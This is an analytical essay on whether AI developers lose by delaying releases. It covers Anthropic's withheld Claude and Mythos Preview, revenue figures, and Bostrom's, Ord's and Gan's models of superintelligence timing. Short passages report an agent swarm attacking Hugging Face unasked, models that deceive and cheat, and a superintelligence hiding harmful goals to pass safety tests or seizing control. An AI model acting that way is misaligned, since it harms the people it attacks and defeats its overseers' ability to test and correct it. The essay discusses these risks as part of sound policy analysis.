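Google released Bard about 22 months after announcing LaMDA and less than four months after ChatGPT launched. The 22 months overstate how long Google held back a finished product, because it would have needed some of that time for testing anyway. Google was cautious for a year and a half, then hurried to respond to OpenAI. The wait did not protect Google's reputation, which Bard's rushed debut significantly damaged, according to Search Engine Land.

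Despite its late start, Google had one of the strongest public models by late 2026, Gemini 4, alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The State of AI puts Google's reported stake in Anthropic at roughly 14 percent, which would be worth about $200 billion at Anthropic's November 2026 valuation. But Google could pay for its recovery out of its search profits, and a smaller company that waited as long might not have recovered.

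### The first Claude

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude in March 2023, about a year after training it and less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic wrote that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then.

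Amodei explained the decision more fully in a February 2026 podcast interview, which NDTV reported. He said Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, but he thought that in return "the world gained a few months".

The delay could have gained about a few months at most. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, after some testing, the public race would have begun three to six months before ChatGPT. Amodei also said that a couple of other companies could already see how powerful such models were. Withholding Claude could not stop them from building their own chatbots, so the gain may have been smaller.

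Anthropic used the delay for safety research. It argued in 2023 that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers needed one to study. Nobody has measured how much safer this research made later models.

The commercial loss is just as hard to measure. Amodei has a reason to describe it as large, since a large loss supports Anthropic's claim to put safety before profit. It is also unclear whether Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT. Anthropic was little more than a year old in the spring of 2022 and might have struggled to serve millions of users.

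### Nine weeks without a public Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations. The programmer Simon Willison explained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare because the model was so good at finding security flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

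The selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) reports that Anthropic backed the programme with $100 million in credits for using the model. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, so the public waited nine weeks for a comparable model. According to mythos.one, an unofficial guide, Fable 5 passes risky requests, such as those about cybersecurity or biology, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the public still did not get its full abilities in those fields.

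For those nine weeks, most customers could not use a much better model. Mythos Preview solved 93.9 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 80.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, then the best Claude on sale. On problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 97.6 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3 percent. These are Anthropic's scores, as listed by WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models.

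Anthropic could stay competitive without Mythos. In mid-April it released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 64.3 percent on a harder coding test, against 57.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly*. By that measure, Anthropic still sold the best coding model on the market.

There is no sign that the restriction hurt Anthropic's sales. Revenue grew by 144 percent to $11.6 billion in the second quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), even though the restriction covered 63 of the quarter's 91 days. Growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was on sale throughout.

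This doesn't mean withholding Mythos helped sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz links the weaker third quarter to users' dislike of several Opus models, concerns about how long Anthropic kept data from Fable, and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Nolan adds that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth.

If a public release of Mythos would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent during the nine weeks, the company gave up roughly $800 million. The 10 percent is a guess, and a shortage of computing power could have reduced the gain. But the publicity had some value. TPI Media Group reported in April that the announcement had met with scepticism as well as alarm, and noted that awe at the technology was good for business ahead of a possible stock market listing.

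The public lost little compared with the earlier cases. Even if every later model had also arrived nine weeks late, the present value of the benefits would have fallen by only about 0.5 percent at a 3 percent discount rate. Whether the delay was worth even that loss depends on how dangerous Mythos was. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The best reason for the delay was therefore the risk that attackers would use the model, rather than the number of flaws it had found.

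### Where the companies stood in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had matched or overtaken OpenAI in revenue, depending on how revenue is counted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes the $81 billion figure from a regulatory filing. This is annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) adds that the figure had risen by $10 billion in a month and that 11,900 customers were paying more than $100,000 a year.

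OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The higher figure counted sales through partners in full, while the lower one counts only OpenAI's share. Anthropic also counts these sales in full, so if a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic counts the whole $100, even though the cloud company keeps part of it.

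The table's quarterly figure for OpenAI comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

| Revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Annualised, September, each company's own method | $71 billion | $50 billion |
| Annualised, September, partner sales counted in full | $71 billion | $70 billion |
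| Latest annualised figure, each company's own method | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |

Counted the same way, Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues were almost equal in September. Anthropic's then kept growing while OpenAI's did not. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays a report that OpenAI was 20 percent below its target at the end of November, largely because GPT-6.2's debut was disappointing. Anthropic raised $81 billion that month in the largest stock market listing ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Google has no single comparable figure because it earns money from AI through search, cloud services and subscriptions.

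In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models were roughly equal on its index of benchmarks, but that Anthropic's scored 17 points higher on tasks taken from Epoch's own work.

Amodei regards Anthropic's record as evidence that restraint and success are compatible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the company had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he gave no amounts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company.

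Anthropic's success shows that a company can hold back a model twice and still lead the industry. Nobody knows how large Anthropic would be if it had launched the first popular chatbot, so how much it lost by waiting is unclear. Two of the three delays were Anthropic's, and it may have succeeded for unrelated reasons, such as its strength in coding. A developer that waited and then failed would have attracted less attention.

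In all three cases, the company kept developing its technology while it held back a product. The shortest delay was nine weeks and the longest was under two years. These cases provide little evidence about a developer that stops improving its models while its rivals continue.

### What the first company keeps

OpenAI's early launch gave it an advantage with individual users. More than three years later, Amodei still said Anthropic had lost that market. People get used to one chatbot and may not bother to try another. The developer can also learn from their conversations where its model fails, and the money they pay helps fund the training of the next one.

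That last effect can be large. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on running models for customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A company with more sales can afford more research, which should give it better models to sell.

A lead might also grow if AI speeds up its maker's research. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, and that a typical engineer produced about eight times as much a day as in 2024. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and AI then doubles the speed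 of research at both. If the gap stays at three months, it now represents twice as much progress.

This is a serious argument against a company pausing its research alone, but a weaker one against withholding a product, because the company can still use an unreleased model to write its own code. The gain may also be smaller than the figures for code suggest, since Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased the amount of code programmers wrote far more than the number of releases they finished.

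Business customers have given the leaders much less security. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. The company now offers customers discounts for signing multi-year contracts they cannot cancel, presumably because it worries they will otherwise switch.

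OpenAI's difficulties in the autumn of 2026 are also evidence against a lasting advantage from being first. It had the best-known product and a head start of several months, yet its revenue stopped growing after one disappointing model. Anthropic started later but had still raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The advantage seems to have lasted among individual users, for whom habit matters most, but to have largely disappeared among businesses, which can compare models and switch suppliers.

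### How long a technical lead lasts

How much a developer loses by holding back a model depends on how soon a rival can offer one as good. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) cites Anthropic's forecast of 2 June that many other companies might have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI similarly estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws. If Anthropic's lead over its rivals was seven months, the nine-week restriction took up about 30 percent of it.

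OpenAI did catch up within about that time. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to defeat a smaller, weakly defended network. OpenAI therefore took at most eight months to build a model with hacking abilities at least comparable to those Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release.

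Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which trail the best American models by some months. The narrow gap in the Stanford AI Index also suggests a short American lead, but a gap in scores can't be converted directly into months, and a small one can hide a larger difference in practical work.

People disagree about how Chinese companies stay so close. One method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This can be much cheaper than working out independently how to produce such answers.

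On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

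Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes conflicting views of how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's view supports tighter restrictions and the other view gives Chinese engineers more of the credit.

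If the official is right, Chinese progress depends partly on American releases, so an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies. If those companies could make most of their progress without American models, they would keep advancing during the slowdown and the American lead would shrink.

Distillation also gives developers a selfish reason to hold models back. Competitors can't train on the answers of a model they can't use, so restricting access to Mythos Preview protected Anthropic's lead as well as other people's software. Fable 5's safeguards also hinder distillation by passing suspected attempts to the weaker Opus 4.8.

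## How long to wait for superintelligence

Nine weeks without Claude Mythos did the public very little harm, but delaying superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in almost every field) could matter much more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If he is right, each week's delay could mean more than a million avoidable deaths. But superintelligence might also kill everyone, which would be irreversible.

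Estimates of how long humanity should wait before launching superintelligence range from no time to millions of years. The disagreement is mostly about whose lives count and how much safer each year of waiting would make the launch.

### Breaking even at a 97 percent risk

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, while other writers have likened it to Russian roulette.

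He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would still be 33 percent.

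This calculation compares launching now with never launching, but comparing it with launching later is more useful, because few people want to wait forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and propose a global ban with no end date, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building it eventually.

### How safety research changes the best date

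Bostrom next assumes that safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. At 10 percent a year, for example, a 20 percent risk falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live for

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P) / m₁

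more years. Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and P is the risk of catastrophe at the time. The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the years that follow.

The table shows the delays that maximise this total in some of his examples, and how they change with a 3 percent discount rate.

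| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 7.5 months |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
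| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 93 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4, an error that a commenter found in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

The longest waits come when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. Very fast research soon removes most of the risk, while very slow research reduces it too little to justify a long wait. The risk can still be large at the best launch date. If it starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, with about a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

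Discounting usually favours a longer wait for superintelligence, because the benefit of a successful launch lies mostly in the distant future, while a failed launch also takes away the next few decades. At a 3 percent discount rate, an average of 1,400 more years of life is worth about 33 years, and an average of 40 is worth about 18. The break-even risk therefore falls from 97 to 44 percent. For an ordinary technology, by contrast, discounting increases the share of the total benefit that is lost through delay.

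This effect weakens, and can reverse, if life after the launch is also much better, because impatient people then want the improvement sooner. For a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay drops from 2.6 years to none with a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good. It rises to 1.1 years if people value an extra year less when they already expect to live a long time.

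### A rule for when to stop waiting

Bostrom's formula also gives a simple rule for deciding whether to wait a little longer. The rule and the calculations that use it are not in his paper.

During a year of waiting, a share m₀ of the population dies, and each of those people loses an expected (1 − P)/m₁ years of later life. In return, people get the year itself, and if P falls by F during the year, each of them also gains F/m₁ expected years. Waiting is worthwhile if the gains are larger than the loss:

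1 + F/m₁ > m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Multiplying both sides by m₁ and rearranging gives

F > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe falls by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year, assuming that the risk is now 20 percent and that the annual death rate is 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 after it.

Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 1/40, which is much too high for a short delay. He chose it because a constant death rate of 2.5 percent gives an average of 40 more years of life. But that rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, while his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, so fewer people would die during a wait of a few years than his model implies.

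At a death rate of 0.8 percent, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than about 0.6 percentage points a year. For a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, using this death rate lengthens the best delay from 8 months to almost 11 years. The true delay would be a little shorter, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages. Using the 0.8 percent rate makes much less difference when research is very fast, since the best delay is short either way.

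Under this rule, the best date also depends on age. An 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying this year should want to launch unless the risk of catastrophe is falling by at least 3.9 points a year. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so for now any such risk is too high for them. Bostrom recognises this conflict and adds that people who are sick, poor or unhappy also have more reason to hurry. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore bring the best date forward.

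Better medicine would lengthen the best delay by lowering the death rate. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

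### Moving quickly and then pausing

The calculations so far have assumed that superintelligence is ready to launch. Bostrom's fuller model separates the time needed to develop it from a deliberate pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to be most productive early in the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them.

In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. At 5 percent a year, the remaining risk falls by less than a quarter over the next five years.

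If the capability already existed and the slower rate applied, the best pause would be about four months for a 5 percent risk, 1.3 years for a risk of 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. If the capability were five years away and the risk were 20 percent, the best plan would be to reach it as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

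Nobody knows whether research will speed up as much as he assumes, and competition between developers may make the pause impossible. Without a pause, hurrying means launching now at a 20 percent risk instead of in five years at about 15.5 percent. With his death rate, launching now still gives people more expected years of life (1,120) than waiting five years (1,049). With a death rate of 0.8 percent, waiting five years is better, at 1,142. The case for moving quickly therefore depends more on the pause than his model suggests.

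Tests can help people decide when to end a pause. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk rises slightly. In both, the results let people launch safer systems sooner and keep working on dangerous ones.

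Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may be less willing to pause again when it would be more useful. Computer hardware may keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban.

His own figures suggest that, with a 20 percent risk, a 1.3-year pause is better than no pause as long as the chance that it becomes a permanent ban is below about 8 percent. The pause raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,215, while a permanent ban would leave people with 40.

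### Objections to the person-affecting calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Häggström cites no survey to support this, but Bostrom also has none to support his model's assumption that people want to maximise their own years of good life.

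Häggström argues that no one should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises the paper for not mentioning consent. He also says that publishing such calculations encourages recklessness, even if their author presents them only as the consequences of one moral view.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections, he replied that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He added that the patient in the surgery comparison presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't resolve the question of consent, because a patient who agrees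 to surgery risks only their own life.

He also argued that concern for other people can favor deploying sooner as well as waiting, since people who want their children to have long lives may also want their parents to live long enough to benefit. This reply accounts for living relatives, but not for the descendants who would never be born if everyone died.

Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed to a footnote that allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. The simplest model then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find killing 97 percent for certain appalling. The commenter argued that the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it would probably leave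 no survivors to rebuild.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. His later models account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, and that many people object to very unequal outcomes. The commenter replied that the problem remains in the later models, but at lower levels of risk. The commenter seems right, because none of those models includes any value from humanity's survival beyond the lives of people who already exist.

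One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19, and people would still expect to live about 1,008 more years.

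The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome and assumes that everyone would share the benefits. Commenters raised the possibility that whoever controlled superintelligence would enslave everyone else, or that only billionaires would get the longer lives. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. If half of humanity did, the break-even risk would still be 94 percent, although the other half would have risked their lives without benefiting. Unequal access therefore matters to the average only when it is extreme.

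### Counting everyone who might live later

An impersonal view counts everyone who might ever exist as well as the people alive today. On this view, avoiding an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, matters far more than reaching superintelligence early. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

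If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1 percent of that time, and a 1 percent chance of extinction would lose just as much on average. If civilisation could last longer, a longer delay would be worth it to avoid the same risk.

Bostrom's advice in 2026 is different because he considers the interests of different people, a distinction he had already recognized in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, notes that a person-affecting view favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die.

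In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord questions whether speeding up progress is good, even for future generations. He considers moving science, technology, institutions and everything else that shapes the quality of life ahead by a year. The effect depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end date is fixed, for instance by the sun burning out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final level. But if progress itself leads to the end, perhaps by producing a weapon that destroys everyone, the end also comes a year sooner, so people lose a year at today's quality of life and get nothing in return.

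Suppose humanity has five periods left, and its quality of life improves until it levels off. The table shows the effect of moving everything forward by one period.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 140 |
| Faster progress, end date fixed | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 170 |
| Faster progress, end comes sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 130 |

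Faster progress adds 30 if the end date is fixed and loses 10 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of a fixed end date is above 25 percent. In Ord's own example, the final years are ten times as good as present ones, so a 10 percent chance is enough. He sees this as a promising way to rescue the case for progress, but he does not say which kind of ending is more likely.

He is also writing about all progress at once, while a decision about superintelligence changes the timing of one technology relative to others. A delay could give safety research and institutions time to catch up, but it could also prolong other dangers that superintelligence might remove. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with other existential risks, and to raise it otherwise.

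The waiting rule can express the same idea if the death rate is replaced by h, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes. If superintelligence would remove those dangers, waiting increases humanity's chance of survival as long as

F > h(1 − P)

Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that balances the same two risks. If other existential risks are 0.1 percent a year and the risk from AI is 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile as long as the AI risk falls by more than 0.08 percentage points a year. Natural disasters alone would justify much less haste. According to Ord, the fossil record suggests that they have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction in a century.

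The impersonal view can still favour speed if the other dangers are large. If they pose a risk of 1 percent a year, the AI risk would have to fall by 0.8 percentage points a year to justify waiting. Bostrom also cites a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that humanity may now be able to build extremely dangerous technologies but not yet be rich enough to spend heavily on protecting itself. Faster growth could then improve humanity's long-run chances of survival by shortening this period, even if it increases the risk at first.

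### Economic growth and learning before adoption

Economists have asked similar questions about technologies that make people richer or extend their lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, considers how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A 1 percent yearly risk adds up to about 33 percent over 40 years. Bostrom reports that the best length of time to run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

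Suppose the first doubling of people's income adds one unit to their well-being. If every later doubling adds another unit, ten doublings add ten. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, ten doublings add just under two, and further growth can never bring the total above two. In the second case, people who are already comfortable should accept very little risk for more income.

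Jones finds that society can tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. His earlier paper with Robert Hall helps explain why. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less, but extra years of life remain valuable. So the case for taking a large risk with superintelligence is much stronger if it extends lives than if it only makes people richer.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use a model to argue for adopting a new technology gradually, because society learns over time whether it is dangerous, and some users may be unable to give it up after a disaster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

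An example shows why it matters whether people can reverse their choice. A technology has a 90 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 1 each year for 30 years and a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of 60. A year of testing would show whether it is safe.

- Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 60, or 21.
- Testing it for a year and adopting it only if it is safe has an expected value of 0.9 × 29, or 26.1.
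- If people could abandon it as soon as the harm appeared, after losing only 2, adopting it now would be worth 26.8.

Testing first is much better when the harm is permanent, and slightly worse when people can stop using the technology in time. Regulators can withdraw a dangerous drug and protect later patients, but they could not withdraw a superintelligence that had already taken control. But testing helps only if it reveals the danger. If people waited a year, learned nothing and adopted the technology anyway, the expected value would fall to 20.1.

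Häggström warns that a superintelligence with harmful goals might hide them. A dangerous system could then pass Bostrom's safety tests more often than his model assumes, and people would learn less from each month of testing.

### Which assumptions divide the authors

The table applies the waiting rule to different assumptions about whose survival matters and what threatens it during the wait. In every row, the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence is 20 percent.

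| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Yearly fall in AI risk needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| An 80-year-old | 5% | 3.9 points |
| Everyone alive, using Bostrom's constant death rate | 2.5% | 1.9 points |
| Everyone alive, using the current death rate | 0.8% | 0.6 points |
| Humanity, if other existential risks are 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
| Humanity, if the only other risks are natural | Under 0.001% | Under 0.0008 points |

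The second and third rows differ because of how the model represents ageing, and better use of population statistics could settle that difference. The disagreement over whether to consider only people alive today or humanity as a whole is mainly moral. Häggström could accept every number in Bostrom's paper and still reject an early launch, because he thinks that future generations count and that nobody should take such a risk without asking the people it would affect.

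Other disagreements are about facts nobody knows yet. Ord asks whether progress will bring humanity's end closer. Jones's answer depends on how much AI would extend lives, and Acemoglu and Lensman's on how much society would learn by waiting. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the risk from superintelligence. If most safety progress can't happen until the system exists, as Bostrom expects, stopping development years earlier would achieve little.

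People who think the current risk is higher have more reason to wait, because a slower fall in risk is enough to justify waiting and there is more risk to remove. At today's death rate, someone who puts the risk at 50 percent should wait as long as it falls by more than about 0.3 percentage points a year. Someone who puts it at 1 percent needs a fall of about 0.7 points a year, which would remove most of the risk within the first year. Even if both count only people alive today, the first may want to wait for decades and the second for a few months at most.

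## Whether one AI developer can afford to slow down

Several companies and at least two governments each decide how fast to develop AI, so no single actor chooses when superintelligence arrives. The drawbacks of a slowdown therefore depend on whether one company, one country's whole industry or rival countries take part.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

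Amodei thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to show the faults that matter. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now learn from studying them. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

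Under Amodei's plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, but Amodei wanted companies to adopt the speed limits together. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead, which implies that slowing down alone could sacrifice both.

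In his November essay, Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly AI can improve AI, and pace development.

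Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that under this law companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect these steps to hurt the company much. But this wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants to make compulsory.

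Amodei also argues that a leading company can lead others to adopt safer practices, partly because the companies compete for the same recruits. He admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company in second place can also set an example, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify the race it encourages.

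### What a developer loses by slowing down alone

Gan models three developers during takeoff, the period from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable and keeps that share fixed throughout. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and each developer is more likely to win if it arrives earlier.

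Racing developers spend 50 percent of their computing power on this research and complete the takeoff period in 18 months. With Gan's numbers, a developer that spends x percent needs T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

Halving the share delays arrival by only 4.1 months because four times as much computing power doubles the speed of research. Computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower developer reaches the later stages with more of it.

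In the model, even a short delay lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize. Each month's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08. If one developer halves its research and the others carry on as before, its chance of winning falls from 33 to about 27 percent. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced, would lower it from 33 to about 31 percent.

Gan also calculates how rivals respond when one developer slows down much more. The last two columns of the table show each company's expected value, calculated by applying Gan's payoff formula to those results. The values allow for the risk of catastrophe and are scaled so that each company's value in the race is 100.

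| Who slows down | Arrival of the slowest developer | Its chance of the prize | Risk of catastrophe | Its value | Value of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 months | 33% | 75% | 100 | 100 |
| One developer, to 5% research | 33 months | 15% | 65% | 97 | 160 |
| One developer, to 0.06% research | 69 months | 1% | 57% | 79 | 210 |
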